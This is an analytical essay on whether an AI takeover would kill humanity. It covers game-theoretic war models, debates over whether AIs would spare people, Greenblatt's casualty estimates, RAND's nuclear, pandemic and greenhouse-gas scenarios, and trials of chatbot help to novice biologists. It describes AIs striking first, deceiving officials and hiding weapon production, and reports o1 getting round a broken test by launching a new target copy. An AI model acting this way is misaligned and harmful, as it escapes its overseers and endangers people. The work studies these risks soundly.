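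Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose humans would have a 70% chance of winning today but only 20% in a few years. Fighting now is worth 0.56 to them. If they wait, the AIs could expect 0.64 from a war and would have no reason to settle for less, so people would get at most 0.36. The AIs could promise to be more generous, but nobody could make them keep the promise. If the years after the shift matter enough, humans do better by attacking first, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack even earlier. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop such a shift in power. AI abilities might grow faster than any country's power ever has. The obvious compromises would themselves change the odds, since an AI that agreed to an off-switch, for instance, would become weaker.

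Goldstein also asks how far a war would go once it started. Human enemies often observe limits, such as sparing cities or not using poison gas, because each side expects the other to do the same. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so too. That trust is easier when both have civilians and cities to protect. AIs might have neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing their own civilians.

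His proposals include limits on how fast AI improves, and property and contract rights for AI systems so that trade makes peace more valuable to both sides. But he analyzes only AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans. Once one side is far stronger, he writes, strategic models are no longer interesting, just as they wouldn't be for people stepping on anthills. His paper helps explain why the struggle for control might kill a great many people, but it doesn't cover what a victorious AI would do with the survivors.

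### The price of leaving Earth alone

An AI that no longer needed or feared people might still spare them because it would cost so little. The simplest way to see this is to work out how much of the Sun's light Earth uses. Earth blocks a disc of light with area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with area 4π*D*², where *D* is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth's share is therefore

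π*r*² / 4π*D*² = (*r* / 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly one part in two billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors could leave a gap to let sunlight through to Earth and still keep more than 99.9999999% of the energy.

Keeping people alive would take much less energy than that. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. This is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if crops turned only a thousandth of the light that falls on a field into food, half a percent of Earth's sunlight would be enough.

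An AI that wants to expand into space may lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight, because the universe is expanding and an AI that sets off later can reach fewer galaxies. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Christiano's guess is similar, between a billionth and a trillionth.

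Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might still ruin the planet and house them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

### Why a low price might not be enough

Some people who want faster AI development argue that a superintelligence will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so. He uses the example of the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's output, but Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 merely because he could spare it. Similarly, an AI that wants nothing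 from Earth would do slightly better by taking the sunlight that reaches it.

People might hope to trade for their sunlight. A country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at producing everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes them all itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

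But this calculation only compares trading with not trading, and Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers often preferred taking Native Americans' land to trading with them, and that people sent many horses to slaughter after cars arrived because the horses' work no longer paid for their hay. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that an AI would value what people could make with Earth's sunlight more than what it could make with that sunlight itself. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take people apart and use the material to build a better trading partner.

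The reply assumes that at least one AI will want more energy however much it already has. Yudkowsky argues that a company that built an AI content with a single solar panel in the woods would regard it as a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 security test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured system nearby, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had the copy print the secret file o1 was looking for. Yudkowsky thinks training on hard problems produces this persistence by default. The incident is good evidence that a model can look for unexpected ways to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model will want unlimited energy, because o1 had a specific task and its run ended once it had the file.

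### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano accepts much of this reasoning for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. But he objects that complete indifference is a strong assumption when sparing people would take so small a share of the AI's resources. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People already spend far more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well, and showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that even a faint preference for people to live would outweigh the tiny material gain from killing them.

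Soares answered that he had deliberately written about an AI with no concern for people, because many readers did not understand why even that would be dangerous. He thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. When Christiano pressed him, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he doesn't count that as sparing anyone.

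They discussed this in more detail in 2023, in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano argued from the example of humans, the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed. He thinks humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, even though evolution was not directed at making them kind. AI developers, in contrast, train their systems to imitate people and expect them to behave kindly. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would have less than a millionth of the kindness humans have.

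Yudkowsky has explained human kindness as the product of about ten peculiarities of our history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks the length of this list is a reason to expect some kindness in AI. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, a different process is likely to contain a few such things too. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still not very clever, but developers continue training an AI after it becomes clever, so training could remove its kindness. However, he thinks this would happen only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

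Soares put more weight on the many forms that concern for weaker creatures can take, most of which he thinks would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant people wishes that ruin all but the most careful of them. It might also prefer to change people, as a person who liked fish might rather teach them the meaning of friendship than give them what they want as fish. Christiano replied that someone trying to help will normally try something else when they see that the help horrifies its recipient. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand.

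Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would not also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate. He denied only that it would be so indifferent to people that tiny material gains would determine how it treated them.

An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it meets later might reward it for keeping humans alive. Christiano suggests that the reward could come from humans in another part of a very large universe who had kept control of their own AI. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind. This is an example of acausal trade,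 in which two parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Soares finds most of these ideas implausible, although he accepts that an AI might sell recordings of human brains to aliens.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) still called the question unresolved after this exchange. Near-certainty is unjustified because humans are the only example available and nobody can measure a trillionth of a future system's preferences. That uncertainty favours Christiano's 50% over a confident prediction that everyone would die. It offers little comfort, though, because he thinks other causes of death are likelier than indifference.

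One of them is conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share at its rivals' expense. An AI might therefore fall too far behind if it delayed even briefly for the sake of people. Soares doubts that such struggles would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

### Putting numbers on the deaths

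Greenblatt's notes contain the most detailed estimates of deaths after a takeover. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent into extremely different people, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

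He starts with industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, compete too fiercely to coordinate, or never act on such a minor aim. That leaves about a 70% chance that people are spared for this reason. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would care considerably more, which makes failure a little less likely. After these and other adjustments, he arrives at the figures for industrial growth below.

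| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including the cases of extinction |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. They cover killing that helps the AIs gain or keep power, as well as deaths in failed takeover attempts. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because winning without doing so would be harder for them. But an AI might spare people to keep its human allies during the transition.

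Altogether he gets a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

In a comment on Soares's post, he originally guessed that there was a 50% chance a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%.

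The result depends heavily on whether the AIs would care about people at all. One reader of the 2025 notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his next step, the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial growth falls from about 70% to about 10%.

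## Is killing everyone physically possible?

Most arguments about an AI in control assume that it could kill everyone. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote the report with Lathrop and Moon, one an engineer and the other a mathematician. Vermeer explained it to a wider audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

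The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. To refute it, a scenario had to kill everyone, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't count. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such predictions were much use to policymakers.

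Vermeer and his colleagues chose three threats often called existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each threat, they worked out how an AI might exploit it and what would stop everyone from dying. RAND (2024) had already assessed all three for the US Department of Homeland Security, along with AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' worries into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Physical limits, such as the difficulty of reaching a remote village, matter in both cases.

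One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but ruling out three scenarios would not confirm it, because there could be others that the team had not thought of.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team supposed that an AI somehow managed to launch them all, and concluded that the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter afterwards would still probably leave survivors. (A nuclear winter is a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities, and it would kill mainly by ruining harvests.)

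A rough calculation shows why the explosions alone would not kill everyone. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If an attacker spread 12,000 warheads evenly over it, each would have to cover 12,500 square kilometres, a square more than 110 kilometres on a side. No real attacker would do this, because most people live on a small part of the land. A war aimed at cities would kill an enormous number of people, but extinction would also require killing those who live far from any target.

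Fallout and smoke reach further than the blasts do. Vermeer writes that there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland, and that even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But a smaller disaster might still kill every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans had they happened today. RAND's conclusion depends on the judgement that some people would find enough to eat until the sky cleared.

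The team saw a serious risk that AI could help start a nuclear war, for example by deceiving the officials who control the weapons, but they thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction.

### Disease and the last survivors

Infected people can carry a disease to places that no one targeted. In the passages of their report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), Vermeer and his colleagues considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They thought that someone could probably design pathogens that were nearly 100% lethal, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. They could not rule out extinction by this route, but they also could not determine whether it was likely.

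There are biological reasons to doubt that a pathogen could kill everyone. Some people may carry rare genetic resistance, and a natural pathogen that kills its hosts too efficiently may lose chances to spread. But disease has driven some species extinct, mostly amphibians, and evolution does not limit a designed pathogen in quite the same way, at least at first.

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to restore the species eventually. Starting from a population of 8.2 billion, the numbers look like this:

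| Share of all people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Every row is a depopulation, and the first would already be the worst disaster in recorded history. The fourth would also meet Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide, but it leaves well over a hundred times as many people as Vermeer thinks the species might need. Between the first row and the fourth, deaths rise by only about 11%, from 7.4 billion to 8.2 billion, while the number of survivors falls a thousandfold. An attacker who could kill seven billion people might therefore still be far from able to kill everyone.

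The table treats the whole population as exposed, which makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. Let *a* be the share of people who catch the disease and *f* the share of infected people who die. The share of humanity that survives is then

1 − *af*.

Suppose the disease kills 99.99% of the people it infects, but 1% of people never catch it. About 82.8 million people would survive, 82 million of whom were never infected. Making the disease deadlier would therefore barely reduce the number of survivors. Even if it killed everyone it infected, fewer than 5,000 people would be left alive only if no more than about one person in 1.6 million escaped infection.

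RAND's researchers see isolated communities as the main obstacle to killing everyone. People would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and some already live far from anyone else. An AI would have to infect these communities despite their isolation or kill them some other way.

The number of survivors is an imperfect guide to whether humanity would recover. If 820,000 survivors were scattered at random, a town of 10,000 people would have one left on average, who would have to find food and then other people. An island community of a few thousand that closed its harbour in time would be in a much better position, with its families and skills intact, even though it would add little to the total. RAND's researchers warn that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could survive the pandemic and die out later. An attacker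 might also combine several methods so that no single one had to kill everybody. A few thousand survivors therefore wouldn't guarantee recovery, though extinction would still require further bad luck or further attacks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament on existential risks that used a similar threshold, counting any event that reduced the population below 5,000 as an extinction. From the participants' forecasts, the paper derives the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would end in extinction. The chance is about 0.2% for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 3.9% for experts in the subject. The estimates differ about twentyfold, but both imply that nearly all such pandemics would leave survivors. They cover engineered pandemics in general, so they probably understate the danger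 from one designed to kill everyone.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum extrapolated from past deaths instead. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted curves to the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year. Curves fitted only to the deadliest years gave an astronomically low annual chance of extinction. The estimates varied widely with the type of curve, and their 95th percentile was about 5%, which the writer considered far too high. In a similar analysis of epidemics, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, the writer answered "possibly". This matches RAND's ranking of disease as more dangerous than war, but it is weak support because nobody in the historical record was trying to kill the whole species with modern technology.

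### Gases that heat the whole planet

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's standard for extinction, even if an AI sped it up. Vermeer expects people would move to new places, as far as the poles if they had to. Carbon dioxide is not potent enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

But industry can make large quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons would make Earth too hot for people to live anywhere. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, and about a hundredth of the mass of carbon dioxide they release each year by burning fossil fuels.

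Isolation can protect people from a pandemic or a bomb, but it would not protect them in this scenario, because the air would warm everywhere. The survival arithmetic therefore matters much less here, since the process that killed the first billion people would eventually kill the last few thousand, unless they could build and maintain shelters against the heat.

The difficulty is producing so much gas without being stopped. An AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, evade international monitoring, and hide its purpose. It would also have to hide the effects, since the world would be getting hotter while governments could still shut the factories down. RAND's researchers wrote that the scenario did "present a true extinction threat" and might falsify their hypothesis, The Sociable reports, but they found it unclear what role AI would play in bringing it about.

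This result deserves more attention than the reassuring parts of the study. If the figure of a few hundred megatons is right, killing everyone is physically possible with things people already know how to make. If the hypothesis survives, it is only because the team could not show conclusively that AI would make the difference.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of their scenarios:

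1. It would have to adopt the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

They argue that the attempt would fail if any requirement were missing. The fourth is necessary because the last survivors would be hard to kill. An AI could use human helpers at the start of a pandemic, but the helpers would die too, and the AI would then need machines to reach isolated communities.

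Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already seen systems capable of scheming and deception. His list therefore describes what to watch for and isn't meant to prove that such an AI will never exist.

The first requirement is the most disputable. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. RAND's researchers think extinction would not be plausible unless someone deliberately sought it, but they limit this claim to the three scenarios they examined. Those scenarios do not include the industrial growth that Soares and Greenblatt describe, which could kill everyone without anyone wanting it. Growth on that scale would need far more industrial capacity than producing a few hundred megatons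 of gas, but an AI that already ran the world's economy would have no reason to hide its factories.

Despite the danger, Vermeer argues against halting AI development. He writes that stopping would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits. They care a great deal, and he does not think they should give those benefits up to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. He supports AI safety research too, and thinks people who doubt that AI could cause extinction should do the same, because the research would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

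The recommendations make sense given RAND's evidence, but the argument against halting doesn't follow from it. Someone who values AI's benefits highly could still accept a ten-year delay if the chance of extinction were high enough. Deciding whether it is high enough requires an estimate of that chance, which the study deliberately avoided making.

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) takes the opposite position and calls for an international ban. It predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless something changes, and argues that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Taken literally, that last argument would justify giving up almost anything for a tiny reduction in the risk. It too is persuasive only with some idea of how large the risk is and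 how much a ban would reduce it.

### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of these dangers, published a reply to RAND the following month. The reply mainly objects that the study began with the wrong task. It argues that people who seize power over a population show enough strength, and do enough damage, to make resistance seem pointless, but seldom kill everyone.

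The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or roughly one in 7,800 of the Netherlands' about nine million inhabitants. The country then surrendered. If the same ratio applied to the world today, an AI could force humanity to surrender by killing about a million people. It might need to kill fewer if it manipulated what people read and believed, or stole money and hired people to work for it.

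The Observatory argues that if an AI had secure control and wanted to cause extinction, it could do so by any means and over any length of time. It also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. In its view, RAND's researchers were trying to predict what a mind far cleverer than their own would do.

The point about the order of events is strong, and it undermines much of RAND's list. An AI that ruled the world would already control the relevant machinery. It would not need to hide its actions from people who could no longer stop it, and it could spend decades building robots to replace human workers. Isolated communities would survive only until the AI attacked them. The only one of RAND's four requirements still in doubt would be whether the AI aimed to cause human extinction.

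History also suggests that control makes killing easier. The German occupiers of the Netherlands murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, whom they could register, round up and deport because they ran the state. An AI with similar power over everyone could order some people to kill others, or have people build weapons under a pretext.

So the study gives little reason to think that people would survive an AI takeover if the AI wanted them dead. But the Observatory's reply does not rebut RAND's physical findings, because it does not recalculate how many people would live through a nuclear winter or how large a founding population would have to be. One reader who criticised the reply asked why it gave no concrete counterexample, since RAND had invited one. The Observatory can fairly answer that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's plan. But this also means that nobody can check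 the plan, and RAND's hypothesis was about whether anyone could describe a conclusive threat.

The Dutch example also starts after the hardest step. Germany had already invaded and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities, whereas an AI would first have to acquire comparable power, possibly while people could still switch off many of its computers. The Dutch commander-in-chief surrendered his forces, but the government escaped to London and stayed in the war. Most of the population expected to go on living under German occupation, and people who expected extermination might fight much harder. However, the Observatory's case is stronger in one respect, because Allied armies eventually liberated the Netherlands, and after a worldwide takeover no one outside would be left to do the same.

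RAND has since looked at loss of control more directly, in an exercise that Vermeer helped to write up. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the participants had to work out what this meant for the United States and recommend a response. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a government's plans, but it can't measure whether an AI would win, because the designers decide how capable the rogue agents are.

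The obstacles RAND identified matter most when the attacker never gains control of the world. A group that released a pathogen, for example, could not count on having decades to search for survivors. Everyone it failed to reach at first would have a chance to hide and prepare, and the surviving authorities would be hunting for the group.

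## Small groups using AI for mass killing

Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do have almost never had the means. The access argument is that AI could give them the means. Making a dangerous pathogen has usually taken years of training, and people who complete that training seldom want to use it for murder. If an AI model could supply the missing expertise, many more people would be able to try, eventually including someone who wanted to.

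This argument focuses mainly on biology because a pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group would not need an army. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus.

### Why anyone would want to

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of omnicide by individuals starts with software that simulates the real world. Companies build it for planning and sell cheap versions to the public. Some customers use it to simulate murder or treason, and they compete on leaderboards for the most shocking act. Talk of destroying humanity becomes common, and because some people are joking, those who mean it are harder to notice. Several groups then use the simulator and their AI systems to rehearse a worldwide attack until they have worked out the problems. When they carry it out, the attacks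 and the conflicts that follow kill most or all people.

Critch and Tsimerman list four motives. Some attackers want justice for what they see as unforgivable evils, such as genocide or harm to the environment. Some want to give AI a fresh start without humanity's flaws. Some believe human life is an endless cycle of unhappiness and want to end it. Others want to feel power and can imagine no greater display of it. The scenario cites the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as evidence that people already hold such views, but that movement asks people to stop having children, which is very different from wanting to kill them.

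The rehearsals are also less useful than the scenario assumes. A simulator can reveal only the problems its designers have modelled correctly, and the attackers could not check its predictions about a worldwide attack without launching one. However, an attacker would not have to want extinction, since a disease released to kill one enemy population could spread to everyone else.

### Counting the people who could try

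Suppose *n* people are capable of an attack, and each has a chance *q* of attempting one in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries for *T* years is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *nT* times. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵀ.

Nobody knows the true value of *q*. If it is one in a million, the results are:

| Capable people | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance in ten years |
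|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.99% |

In this model, people's willingness to kill stays the same, and the chance of an attempt rises from negligible to likely only because more people are capable of making one.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people copy one another and join movements. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no capable person would ever try, and a 10% chance that an ideology has spread which gives each capable person a one-in-100,000 chance of trying each year. The average chance per person is still one in a million a year. But with a million capable people, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is about 10% instead of 63%. If the ideology has spread, the expected number of attempts is about ten a year. So for the same average, shared motives make a year with any attempts less likely,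 but a year with several more likely.

The model also keeps *q* constant while *n* grows. A trained virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. Someone who learned from a chatbot might have neither, which would raise *q*. But most of the newly capable people might be students or hobbyists who never think about weapons, which would lower it.

The most misleading simplification is to treat every attempt as a success. If only a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, replacing *q* with *qs* gives the chance of a successful attack. With a million capable people and one success in every hundred attempts, the yearly chance falls from 63% to about 1%.

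### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether AI makes more people capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with dual-use work in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

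Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The study did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

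The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, but could study at home, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks.

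Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls it a snapshot in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti wants researchers to run such trials about every six months and to start piloting studies of whether AI helps experts, which this trial did not examine.

AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison.

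One explanation for the contrast is that a chatbot cannot teach a beginner manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found another, which is that the models had often given bad advice on choosing materials and a method, a problem that needed no manual skill. In one core task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the practical stage with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That figure may overstate how much good advice would help, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make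 several of these mistakes, and the reanalysis makes the trial considerably less reassuring about current models.

### What forecasters made of it

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

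This forecast offers a rough check on the access model. If the whole 0.2% came from deliberate attacks by the 30,000 people who had basic virus-assembly skills in 2022, each of them would have about a one in 15 million chance per year of causing such an outbreak. A million equally dangerous people would bring the yearly chance to about 6%, which is about thirty times the forecast but far below the 63% in the table. The forecast also covers laboratory accidents, so the part due to attacks must be less than 0.2%.

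The forecasters expected risk to rise more slowly than beginners' skill. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate for the outbreak rose only to 0.7%. At 50% success, it was 1.3%. This makes sense if much of the danger comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled, or if beginners would still face other obstacles.

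### How a developer rates its own models

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological dangers into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could stand in for scarce experts in making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because weaknesses limit how far it can replace human expertise. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make chemical or biological weapons.

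CB-1 matters most for the access argument. It determines which safeguards a model gets, but it does not mean anyone has observed a beginner make a weapon with the model's help. CB-2 matters more for extinction, since no known disease has come close to killing everyone.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from tests in which participants used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were. The blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision, but objects that nobody has explained what score would have changed it, and doubts that these tests will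 give advance warning of a sudden improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records that the threshold for novel weapons changed in August, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

### Whether practical skill will stop them

The most common objection is that instructions are not enough. In Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, says that having a recipe is different from being able to follow it. An attacker would also need equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars.

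Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

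This reply also creates a problem for the access argument. If basic skills are enough and so many people already have them, something else must explain why attacks are so rare. Perhaps almost nobody wants to attack, or other steps are harder than Jia and colleagues suggest. Either way, an AI that taught only the basic skills would add less danger than the model implies, though one that supplied expert judgement would be more worrying.

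Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, expects the more immediate danger to come from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. She argues that AI amplifies their expertise instead of replacing it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The known cases partly support her. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Digi24 counts five such cases, but notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. It also describes an alleged plot in India, in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to research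 a poison, though it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

### Whether defences can keep up

Defences can reduce both the number of people capable of an attack and the share of attempts that succeed. If ten times as many people become capable but each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed, the chance of a successful attack stays about the same.

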